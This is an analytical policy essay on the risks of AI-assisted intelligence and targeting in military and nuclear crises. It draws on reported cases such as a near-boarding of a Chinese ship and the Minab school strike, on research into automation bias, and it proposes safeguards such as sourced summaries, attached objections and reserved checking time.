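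The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A chatbot's answer pasted into an email might have prompted questions. But the familiar format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, as Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Commanders trust that format because producing it normally involves collecting and checking sources, but a chatbot can produce it without doing either.

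CNN reports that unnamed "officials" found the error when they "dug deeper" into the report just before the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered it, which looks like a misreading, since CNN describes the analyst as the person who put the report together. The published accounts do not explain why the officials looked. A routine check would probably catch the next false report too, but that report might get through if the officials looked only because one sceptical officer happened to ask a question.

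One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have been an escalation, and according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, it would probably have caused a serious diplomatic incident. But China might have protested without fighting, as it did in 1993, when American intelligence agencies wrongly believed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the Yinhe for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. China demanded an apology but did not get one.

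That mistake did not require a chatbot, so the 2026 case does not show that AI has made false reports more common, but it does show that one analyst can now produce a convincing one quickly. CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, which gives no details. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

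### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ, partly because some cover only children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* estimates that 120 children died. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, cites a Bloomberg investigation that found at least 123 children were killed, and reports of total deaths ranging from 150 to 175. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*.

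The United States had once classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but used a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Commanders never got the note. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database, and the New York Times reported that the imagery in use was seven years old. The Decoder's account of the note comes from the Los Angeles Times, which was apparently carrying an earlier Bloomberg report.

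The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about these faults, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both systems, did not address them directly, and a spokesperson referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

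Commanders could also have asked for target vetting, an optional process that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it was unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process for the school.

### What part did AI play?

American forces chose targets in Iran with help from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and suggests what to strike. The software included Anthropic's Claude model. The Decoder reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the software produced hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours, which helped the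 United States hit more than 1,000 targets.

Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site. Citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, it also reported that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. The headline on Erfan's summary, that the Pentagon "blames AI", therefore overstates Bloomberg's reporting. The Pentagon has not published the review.

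Others mainly blame the outdated record. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates using outdated intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, also identifies the basic problem as a record that had not been updated to reflect changes at the site. If this was the only cause, a planner using the same database without AI could have picked the same building.

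Retired Gen. David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but an officer could have approved a target that Maven recommended from an out-of-date record, in which case all three accounts would be true. It would be more useful to know what that officer saw, how long he or she had, and whether the recommendation made a further check seem unnecessary. Lawmakers asked soon after the strike whether a human had verified the target, and still had no official answer when Livingstone wrote in late March.

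Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who once led the Pentagon programme from which Maven grew, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. The shortage of people to check targets therefore predated the software. AI may have made it easier to fight a large air campaign without first fixing that shortage.

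### Summaries without sources

A commander reading the report on the Chinese ship would have wanted to know which parts came from the manifest, from intercepts and from the internet, but the chatbot merged them into one conclusion. Officials learned that the analyst had used AI only when they examined the report, so this cannot have been obvious from the text. Schuler notes that the Pentagon's own principles call for military AI to be traceable. American intelligence standards also require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and explain their uncertainty.

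During the Cuban missile crisis, CIA director John McCone told Kennedy's advisers that he did not know whether any Soviet warheads had reached the island. A fluent summary can easily leave out such an admission, because where evidence is missing there is nothing to summarise. Human staff also omit or play down awkward uncertainties, but a leader can question the person who wrote the paper. In the ship case, the analyst could not have explained the chatbot's conclusion without going back to the original intelligence.

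### Do officials trust machines too much?

Commanders might still check a smooth report, unless they are subject to automation bias. The best-known evidence of this bias among professionals comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a flight simulator a false computer message that an engine was on fire. The pilots shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed it was normal. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire, though there had been none.

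Experiments with government officials have had different results. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked 1,345 Dutch civil servants to make hypothetical decisions about teachers' jobs. Some were told that a prediction came from an algorithm, and others that the same prediction came from a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This may be partly because a scandal was then in the news about a government algorithm that had wrongly marked families as likely benefit cheats. The study compared trust in the two sources, so it doesn't show that people checked either of them enough.

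Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to war in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft, with suggestions from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too readily, and those who knew most were better at judging when to follow it. Most officers have more practice than the public at doubting reports. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models, according to The Jerusalem Post. Many of them will have just enough experience with AI to trust it too readily.

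Together, these studies suggest that people's deference to a machine depends partly on its record. The pilots were responding to a warning system that had nearly always been right and that they had trained to obey. In Tao's study, one obvious mistake removed most of the supposed AI's influence. An AI system that is usually accurate may therefore be the hardest to question when it is wrong, because the commander using it has little recent experience of catching its errors.

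### When a second opinion adds nothing

The usual way to guard against an analyst's mistake is to ask a second analyst. This works only if the two can make different mistakes, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 2% of alarming claims about ships are true, and each analyst flags 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones as credible. Out of 10,000 claims, 200 are true and 9,800 are false, so one analyst will flag 180 true claims and 980 false ones. A flagged claim therefore has a 180 in 1,160 chance of being true, or about 16%, which is much higher than 2% but still means the claim is probably false.

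If a second analyst checks the same claims independently, the chance that a claim flagged by both is true rises to about 62%, because the second analyst rejects nine-tenths of the first one's false alarms.

| Who flags the claim | True claims | False claims | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| Two independent analysts | 162 | 98 | 62% |
| Two analysts, same model, same errors | 180 | 980 | 16% |
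| Two analysts, the second repeating the first half the time | 171 | 539 | 24% |

If both analysts ask the same model and accept its answers, the second will flag the same claims as the first. The chance stays at 16%, but a commander who thinks the analysts worked separately will believe it is 62%. Even if the second analyst copies the first one's judgment only half the time and judges independently otherwise, two flags raise the chance to only 24%. Two reports written with the same chatbot may also differ in wording and emphasis, which makes them look more independent than they are.

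Real models are less uniform than this. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the same model often gave different answers to the same question, so repeating a question can sometimes expose an error. Repeating the question is less likely to help if the error comes from the model's source documents, since every run draws on them.

If dozens of analysts in different commands use the same AI model, they may repeat the same error, and their reports may not show that they share a source. Analysts also shared errors before they used AI. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that four sources had described Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories. The main source, a defector code-named Curveball, had given a false account, and the others did not provide the independent support Powell thought he had. But investigators could at least count the human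 sources and ask where each had got his information.

### Corrections that go nowhere

Another of Powell's four sources was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified as a fabricator in May 2002. Nobody withdrew his original report or linked the warning to it, so other analysts kept using the report. Much the same happened with the 2019 note on Minab. In each case someone inside the system had found the mistake, but readers of the original record had no way to learn of it.

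The Minab analyst does not seem to have faced any pressure to stay silent, so this problem differs from that of an official who is afraid to disagree. No named office had to answer the note, as one must with a State Department dissent cable, though such a cable may have little effect. A commander looking at the target database would have seen the site listed as a naval facility, with no sign that anyone doubted it.

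Software that works from the database will repeat the database's errors much faster than people can. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Maven could read the tool that held the note. If it couldn't, better summarising would not have helped. But AI could also help find errors in the database, because a program can compare thousands of records with other sources far more often than a short-staffed office can. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. A public map is a better check than a second model reading the same database, because the people who update the map don't rely on military records.

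After the Minab strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The article also reports that the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. Public evidence does not yet show whether the new checks catch mistakes that the old ones missed.

### A thousand targets in a day

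Hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours means hitting one every 86 seconds on average. Each check can take longer than that, because many people work at once and planners prepare most targets in advance. If, hypothetically, it takes an analyst an hour to confirm that a building is still what the database says it is, checking 1,000 targets would keep 125 analysts busy for an eight-hour shift. Software that doubles the number of proposed targets doubles that work, unless commanders accept less thorough checks.

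American forces struck more than 3,000 targets within days, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, while the systems that let people review lethal decisions were underfunded. Erfan's summary describes an AI system doing work that used to take human analysts hours. Some of that time went into routine searching and is no loss, but an analyst might also have used it to look at a recent photograph and notice a playground.

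Experienced operators have made mistakes under time pressure before. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found in a review that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it. The missiles they were defending against could arrive within minutes, so they did not have time to check everything.

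The commanders in the 2026 cases had more time. The United States chose the day on which to attack Iran, and the note on Minab was seven years old. The pace of the first day may explain why nobody caught the error at the end, but not why the error was still there. A cargo ship moves slowly enough to follow, as the navy followed the Yinhe, although the accounts do not say how near the Chinese ship in the 2026 case was to its destination. In both cases the Americans probably chose at least some of the hurry.

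Officials have a reason to want speed. They told CNN that the United States must not fall behind on AI in case it has to fight China. In such a war, a force that checks every target twice could lose to one that doesn't. But a system built for that war will also be used in slower crises, where taking a few more hours would do little harm and might prevent a clash. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in January to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to AI. Some of those barriers are presumably just paperwork, but an officer in a hurry could see target vetting as one too.

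As AI has spread, the military has also been left without a single standard for verifying what the software produces, and different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, according to CNN. After the story of the ship came out, three senior senators demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter from Democratic lawmakers to defence officials, complaining that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

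## How should AI decision support be fitted to these structures?

American rules on AI and nuclear weapons mostly protect the last two stages of a decision, the president's choice and the order that follows. The errors over the Chinese ship and the Minab school arose earlier, in the information stage, where there are fewer rules and the military already relies on AI.

### The rules so far

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step but say much work remains. The agreement is informal, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, would like a binding one that covers more nuclear powers and that each signatory also writes into its own law. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify, but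 think a formal public promise would give signatories more to lose by cheating.

A month later Biden signed the annual defence act. A short statement in it, U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, holds that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section does not mention the advice that leads to the decision, and it sets no penalty or procedure. The following year's act requires the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee, according to LawAI.

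*The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who knew of "no standing guidance" inside the Pentagon on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command. According to Futurism, a senior official replied that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons.

Congress has been considering stricter rules for 2027. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft does not include Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. For autonomous weapons and military AI, it would require human supervision, a way to stop the system, records of the data and logic behind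 each choice of target, and a repository of failures and near misses.

The House committee's bill comes closest to regulating AI advice. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes an amendment that would require the Pentagon to update its policy on AI used to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

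The administration, meanwhile, wants faster adoption. The January 2026 AI strategy of the Pentagon, now renamed the Department of War, calls for wide access to leading models. Small Wars Journal reports that on 5 June Trump told the department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The Senate draft also encourages wide use of these systems, and for testing it would rely on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

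### Why a human decision at the end is not enough

Suppose software sorts 400 intelligence reports overnight and forwards 12 of them. A staff officer asks a model how to respond, and it proposes three options: a small, a medium and a large strike. The president picks the small one, and officers carry it out. Even if the weapons were nuclear, this would satisfy the agreement with China and the 2024 act, because humans chose and executed the strike. But the president never heard about the other 388 reports, and nobody asked whether to strike at all.

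How a user words a question can narrow the model's answer just as much. Elbaum and Panter imagine an officer at US European Command who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Moscow. The officer has already decided that Moscow is planning something and needs deterring. Kennedy also started from a narrow set of options in October 1962, when he began with a list of possible attacks on Cuba.

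In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Christopher Ford accepts that decisions can pass to AI in practice while humans still formally make them. He cites a press account of operators approving an algorithm's targets with "Accept. Accept. Accept.", but adds that an outsider can't tell whether the operators had stopped thinking or the software was simply very good. Ford thinks the important comparison is between AI and the procedures it would replace.

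This is a fair standard, and applying it leads to different conclusions in different crises. In a missile attack, the president gets only a very short briefing, so the advice could be improved a lot, but there is almost no time to check a new tool's output. In a crisis that lasts days, a president can already hear debates like ExComm's, and careless use of AI could make the advice worse.

Training is the usual answer to overreliance. *AI In The Line Of Fire* argues that people with authority over targets should know an AI system's abilities and limits as well as they know their human colleagues'. This will be hard for a president, who may first use the system in a crisis, and for everyone else if the model changes every few months. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. But the pilots who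 shut down a healthy engine in a simulator had plenty of experience with automation. Experience probably helps most when it includes seeing the system fail.

### Would AI help a leader in a nuclear crisis?

Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Nuclear uses are a lower priority, apart from work such as protecting nuclear communications from hackers. A president in a nuclear crisis is therefore likely to depend on AI first through ordinary intelligence reports and conventional war plans. A ban on letting AI make launch decisions would not affect these uses.

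In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin warn that such uses of current systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up a spiral of escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information, even without a malicious user or a superhuman machine (Slovic and Lin, 2026). Lin does not oppose all nuclear uses of AI, however, and has written that it could strengthen human control over the weapons in suitable contexts (Lin, 2025).

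Software that summarises reports may not reduce overload. It shortens each report but also makes reports easier to write, so a staff that used to send the president three papers can send thirty. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, adds that more information does not guarantee a better decision. A system may detect a missile launch correctly but lack the political and military context to judge whether the launch is a threat.

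Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation wants the Pentagon to use AI for one of the hardest judgements in a crisis, how an adversary will respond. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, imagines that the United States is considering a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model of China's leaders, aims and forces might give these chances:

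| Chinese response | Chance in Peters's example |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

Commanders would treat the AI's forecast as one input among several, and humans would still make the decision. Some commanders seem to want such a tool. According to Futurism, Jacquelyn Schneider said she had heard them ask for something that could draw on all the results of a war game during a crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* predicts that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by influencing how people think about escalation.

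Peters's format is useful because it includes less likely responses. A summary of the most likely response would mention only conventional attacks, but his list also shows a 12% chance of nuclear war. The advisory board that studied Able Archer wanted intelligence estimates to include less likely possibilities too.

It is hard to know whether 12% is right. To check that events forecast at 10% happen one time in ten, researchers need many comparable forecasts and their outcomes, and the United States has never fought a war with a nuclear-armed China. If the true chance were 30%, nobody could show it beforehand. Peters argues that if models can predict an adversary better than humans can, "it's irresponsible not to use them". This is reasonable, but it is almost impossible to test whether models predict better in the case of nuclear war, and a figure such as 68% looks more precise than an adviser's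 "probably".

Both sides of this debate agree that humans should decide, but they disagree about how quickly. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Peters also quotes the retired general Jack Shanahan, who thinks that greatly speeding up nuclear decisions would probably do more harm than good. But a leader can use faster analysis without making faster decisions.

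### When less discretion is useful

Schwartz and Horowitz study a case in which a government might want to give up its freedom to back down. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite retaliation. If a leader hands the launch decision to a computer that will fire when an adversary crosses a set line, the threat no longer depends on anyone's willingness to accept that retaliation.

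Researchers gave more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some people read that humans controlled the Russian weapons, others that an automated system would launch them. When the launch was automated, the public was over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat, and the politicians were nine points more likely to support backing down.

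These effects are modest, and the politicians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about it, and advise NATO countries not to automate their own weapons, because automated weapons could malfunction, be hacked or be trusted too much.

In October 1962, ExComm agreed to bomb any site that shot down a U-2. The agreement could have worked like an automatic threat, but Kennedy kept the final order for himself. A leader who gives up discretion can influence an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. If an AI system quietly narrows a leader's options, the leader loses freedom to refuse and gains no bargaining advantage.

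### Authority: sources, options and instructions

A leader who has the power to refuse advice also needs grounds for refusing it. The Pentagon's existing principle that military AI should be traceable suggests the first design rule: every claim in an AI summary should link to its source and show when someone last checked it. Under this rule, a planner looking at the Minab site would have seen that the imagery was seven years old.

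The summary should also list what is still unknown. This rule is inferred from John McCone's admission of uncertainty about Soviet warheads in Cuba. A person has to write or check the list because, as Elbaum and Panter point out, a model can't detect by itself when relevant context is missing.

The main drawback is that a summary that reveals its sources may have to go to fewer people to protect secrecy. In 1983, secrecy about a source similarly delayed a report to Lt. Gen. Leonard Perroots. Analysts could sometimes describe the kind of source and say how many independent sources there are without naming them.

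When AI drafts options, the set should include waiting and at least one diplomatic step, worked out in as much detail as the military ones. This is an inference from 1962, when work on the military options began before work on the diplomatic ones. AI could help because it can draft a negotiating proposal as quickly as a strike plan. This rule might tilt decisions towards caution, so each option also needs an estimate of what happens if the adversary uses the delay to prepare an attack. Staff could still meet the rule with a weak proposal that nobody would choose.

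The leader's staff should also be able to see the instructions given to the model. Elbaum and Panter found that a short addition to the prompt can make a small model escalate much less, so a hidden sentence could tilt a paper toward or away from escalation. The White House and the Joint Chiefs could agree on standing instructions before a crisis and mark any later changes on the paper. No source proposes this arrangement, but it follows from the experiment. Officials would probably argue about the wording of the prompts, which they don't do now because nobody sees them.

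### Dissent: separate evidence and attached objections

If every adviser reads the same AI summary, they may agree because they share its errors. At least one adviser should therefore form a view from the raw evidence before seeing the summary. This rule is an inference from the calculation about two analysts who use the same model.

Giving advisers different models is easier than having an independent reader check the raw evidence, but it offers weaker protection. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and two models that search the same outdated database will both find the outdated record. However, reading 400 reports at three minutes each would take 20 hours, so the independent reader should begin with the few reports on which the case for force depends.

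A model told to argue the other side is no substitute for this reader because, like any devil's advocate, it would probably be less persuasive than a sincere critic. It could still help find evidence for a sincere critic to present.

An objection should stay attached to the claim it disputes. If an analyst doubts that a building is a naval facility, that doubt should appear wherever the building's record appears, including in AI summaries, until a named office answers it. The 2019 note on Minab suggests this rule, and American law already treats objections from members of the Joint Chiefs in a similar way.

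A system that records objections can fill up with trivial ones, and an official could use it to stall a policy he or she dislikes. Officials keeping quiet may be a worse problem in 2026, because a vindictive superior could use a permanent record to find out who objected. The software could show readers the objector's expertise while an independent office keeps the name. But a president who wanted to question the objector would then have to wait for that office to arrange it.

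### Time: checking and deadlines

If AI saves staff three hours, they should reserve that time for checking the claims behind the case for force rather than automatically deciding three hours sooner. This rule is an inference from the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when warning crews got the right answer by taking extra time. Agahi describes checks that AI could assist, such as comparing a suspected launch's heat signature with those of known missiles, or looking for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

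Whether to wait depends on how likely the check is to change the answer. Let *p* be the chance that it will show the report to be false, *M* the harm of a mistaken strike and *D* the harm of delay if the report is true. Assuming the check is reliable, waiting is worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

If there is a 10% chance that the report is false, waiting makes sense when a mistaken strike would do more than nine times as much harm as the delay. If the chance is 25%, the threshold falls to three times. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but to use the formula, advisers have to say how likely they think an error is and what they would lose by waiting.

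The rule would help little in a missile attack, where there are so few minutes to save. Even in slower crises, an enemy may use the time. Commanders therefore need an exception for attacks already under way. A civilian should help define it beforehand, because officers in a hurry will be tempted to stretch it.

Any paper that urges action by a certain hour should also state who set the deadline, on what evidence, and what a leader would lose by missing it. This last recommendation is an inference from Gen. Curtis LeMay's mistaken warning that the missiles in Cuba would vanish into the woods, and from the railway timetables of 1914. It would add another argument when people have little time for one.

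*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) recommends after-action reports on where AI helped or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The Senate draft's repository would give these boards material to examine. Advisers may speak less freely if they expect investigators to read everything they said, as Gen. Omar Bradley might have in 1951. The records could therefore cover what the software received and produced, and leave out private advice to the president.

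### An invented crisis day

In a hypothetical crisis, an island republic disputes a strait with a larger neighbour. At 05:40 an explosion sinks one of the republic's patrol ships, and 31 sailors are missing. By 06:10 an AI summary, citing three intelligence reports, gives an 85% chance that the neighbour's submarine torpedoed the ship. Without AI, the staff would not have finished the summary until 09:40.

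The president's defence minister follows the links and finds that all three reports rely on one recording from one underwater microphone. A duty officer has written in the list of unknowns that nobody has examined the wreck or seen a submarine since the previous day. The 85% may still be right, but it rests on much less evidence than it seemed to.

At 06:40 the head of the navy proposes bombing the neighbour's submarine base by 09:00, while three submarines are still in port. The paper has to explain where the deadline comes from. A satellite photograph shows crews loading supplies, which suggests that the submarines will sail soon but doesn't show at what hour. The head of the navy thinks they will leave on the morning tide.

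The software has drafted two versions of the strike. Under the rule on options, the staff also prepare a hotline call to the neighbour's leader and a plan to send an underwater drone to the wreck. The drone can get there by 09:30. Each plan includes its risks, and one listed for the drone plan is that the submarines may be gone by then.

A sonar analyst has meanwhile listened to the recording without reading the summary. At 07:45 she reports that the sound fits an old sea mine about as well as a torpedo. Her objection appears beside the 85% in the president's copy. The head of naval intelligence, who has to answer it, says a torpedo is more likely because nobody has found a mine in the strait for twenty years. He accepts perhaps a one-in-four chance that the drone will clear the neighbour of blame.

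At 08:15 the president decides to wait, because she thinks bombing a country that did nothing would do far more than three times as much harm as letting some submarines leave port. She calls the neighbour's leader, who denies the attack, and moves her own ships out of the strait. The drone's result will arrive just before 09:40, when the staff would have finished the first summary without AI, so she has spent the time AI saved on checking its conclusion.

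If the drone finds fragments of a mine, the rules will have helped prevent a war. If it finds parts of a torpedo, the president will have lost the chance to hit three submarines in port, and one of them may sink another ship. The head of the navy would then have been right about both the attack and the deadline, but the president's decision to wait could still have been sensible, given what she knew at 08:15.

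### Trying the rules in exercises

Organisers could plant errors in an exercise and compare teams with a rule to similar teams without one. Half the scenarios should involve a real attack that calls for a forceful response. If the teams with a rule hold back in every scenario, the rule has made them more timid without improving their judgement.

| Rule | Where it comes from | What to test |
|---|---|---|
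| Link claims to dated sources | Pentagon principle of traceability | Plant an outdated record and count who notices |
| List what is unknown | Inference from Cuba, 1962 | Remove a key fact and see whether anyone asks for it |
| Include options short of force | Inference from Cuba, 1962 | Vary the options and compare choices in real and false attacks |
| Show the model's instructions | Inference from Elbaum and Panter | Slip in a hawkish or dovish sentence and see who finds it |
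| Give one adviser raw evidence | Inference from shared-source errors | Put an error in the summary and count how often the adviser repeats it |
| Attach objections to claims | Inference from Minab | Enter an objection and see whether it reaches the commander |
| Reserve saved time for checking | Inference from false alarms | Record how the saved minutes are spent and which errors come to light |
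| Explain deadlines | Inference from 1914 and 1962 | Plant a false deadline and see whether anyone questions it |
| Review failures | Mackiewicz and the Senate draft | Repeat a scenario after a review and see whether the error recurs |

A test would need about 60 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a rule that cut the share of teams ordering a mistaken strike from 30% to 10%. A government has only one cabinet, so most of the teams would have to consist of staff officers and diplomats. Senior officials could then try the most promising rules in the yearly practice that Chambers and colleagues recommend for nuclear decisions.

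The rule on objections is the hardest to test in exercises. An officer can tell someone playing the president that the intelligence is wrong without risking their career, so the results will probably overstate how often people would object in a real crisis.
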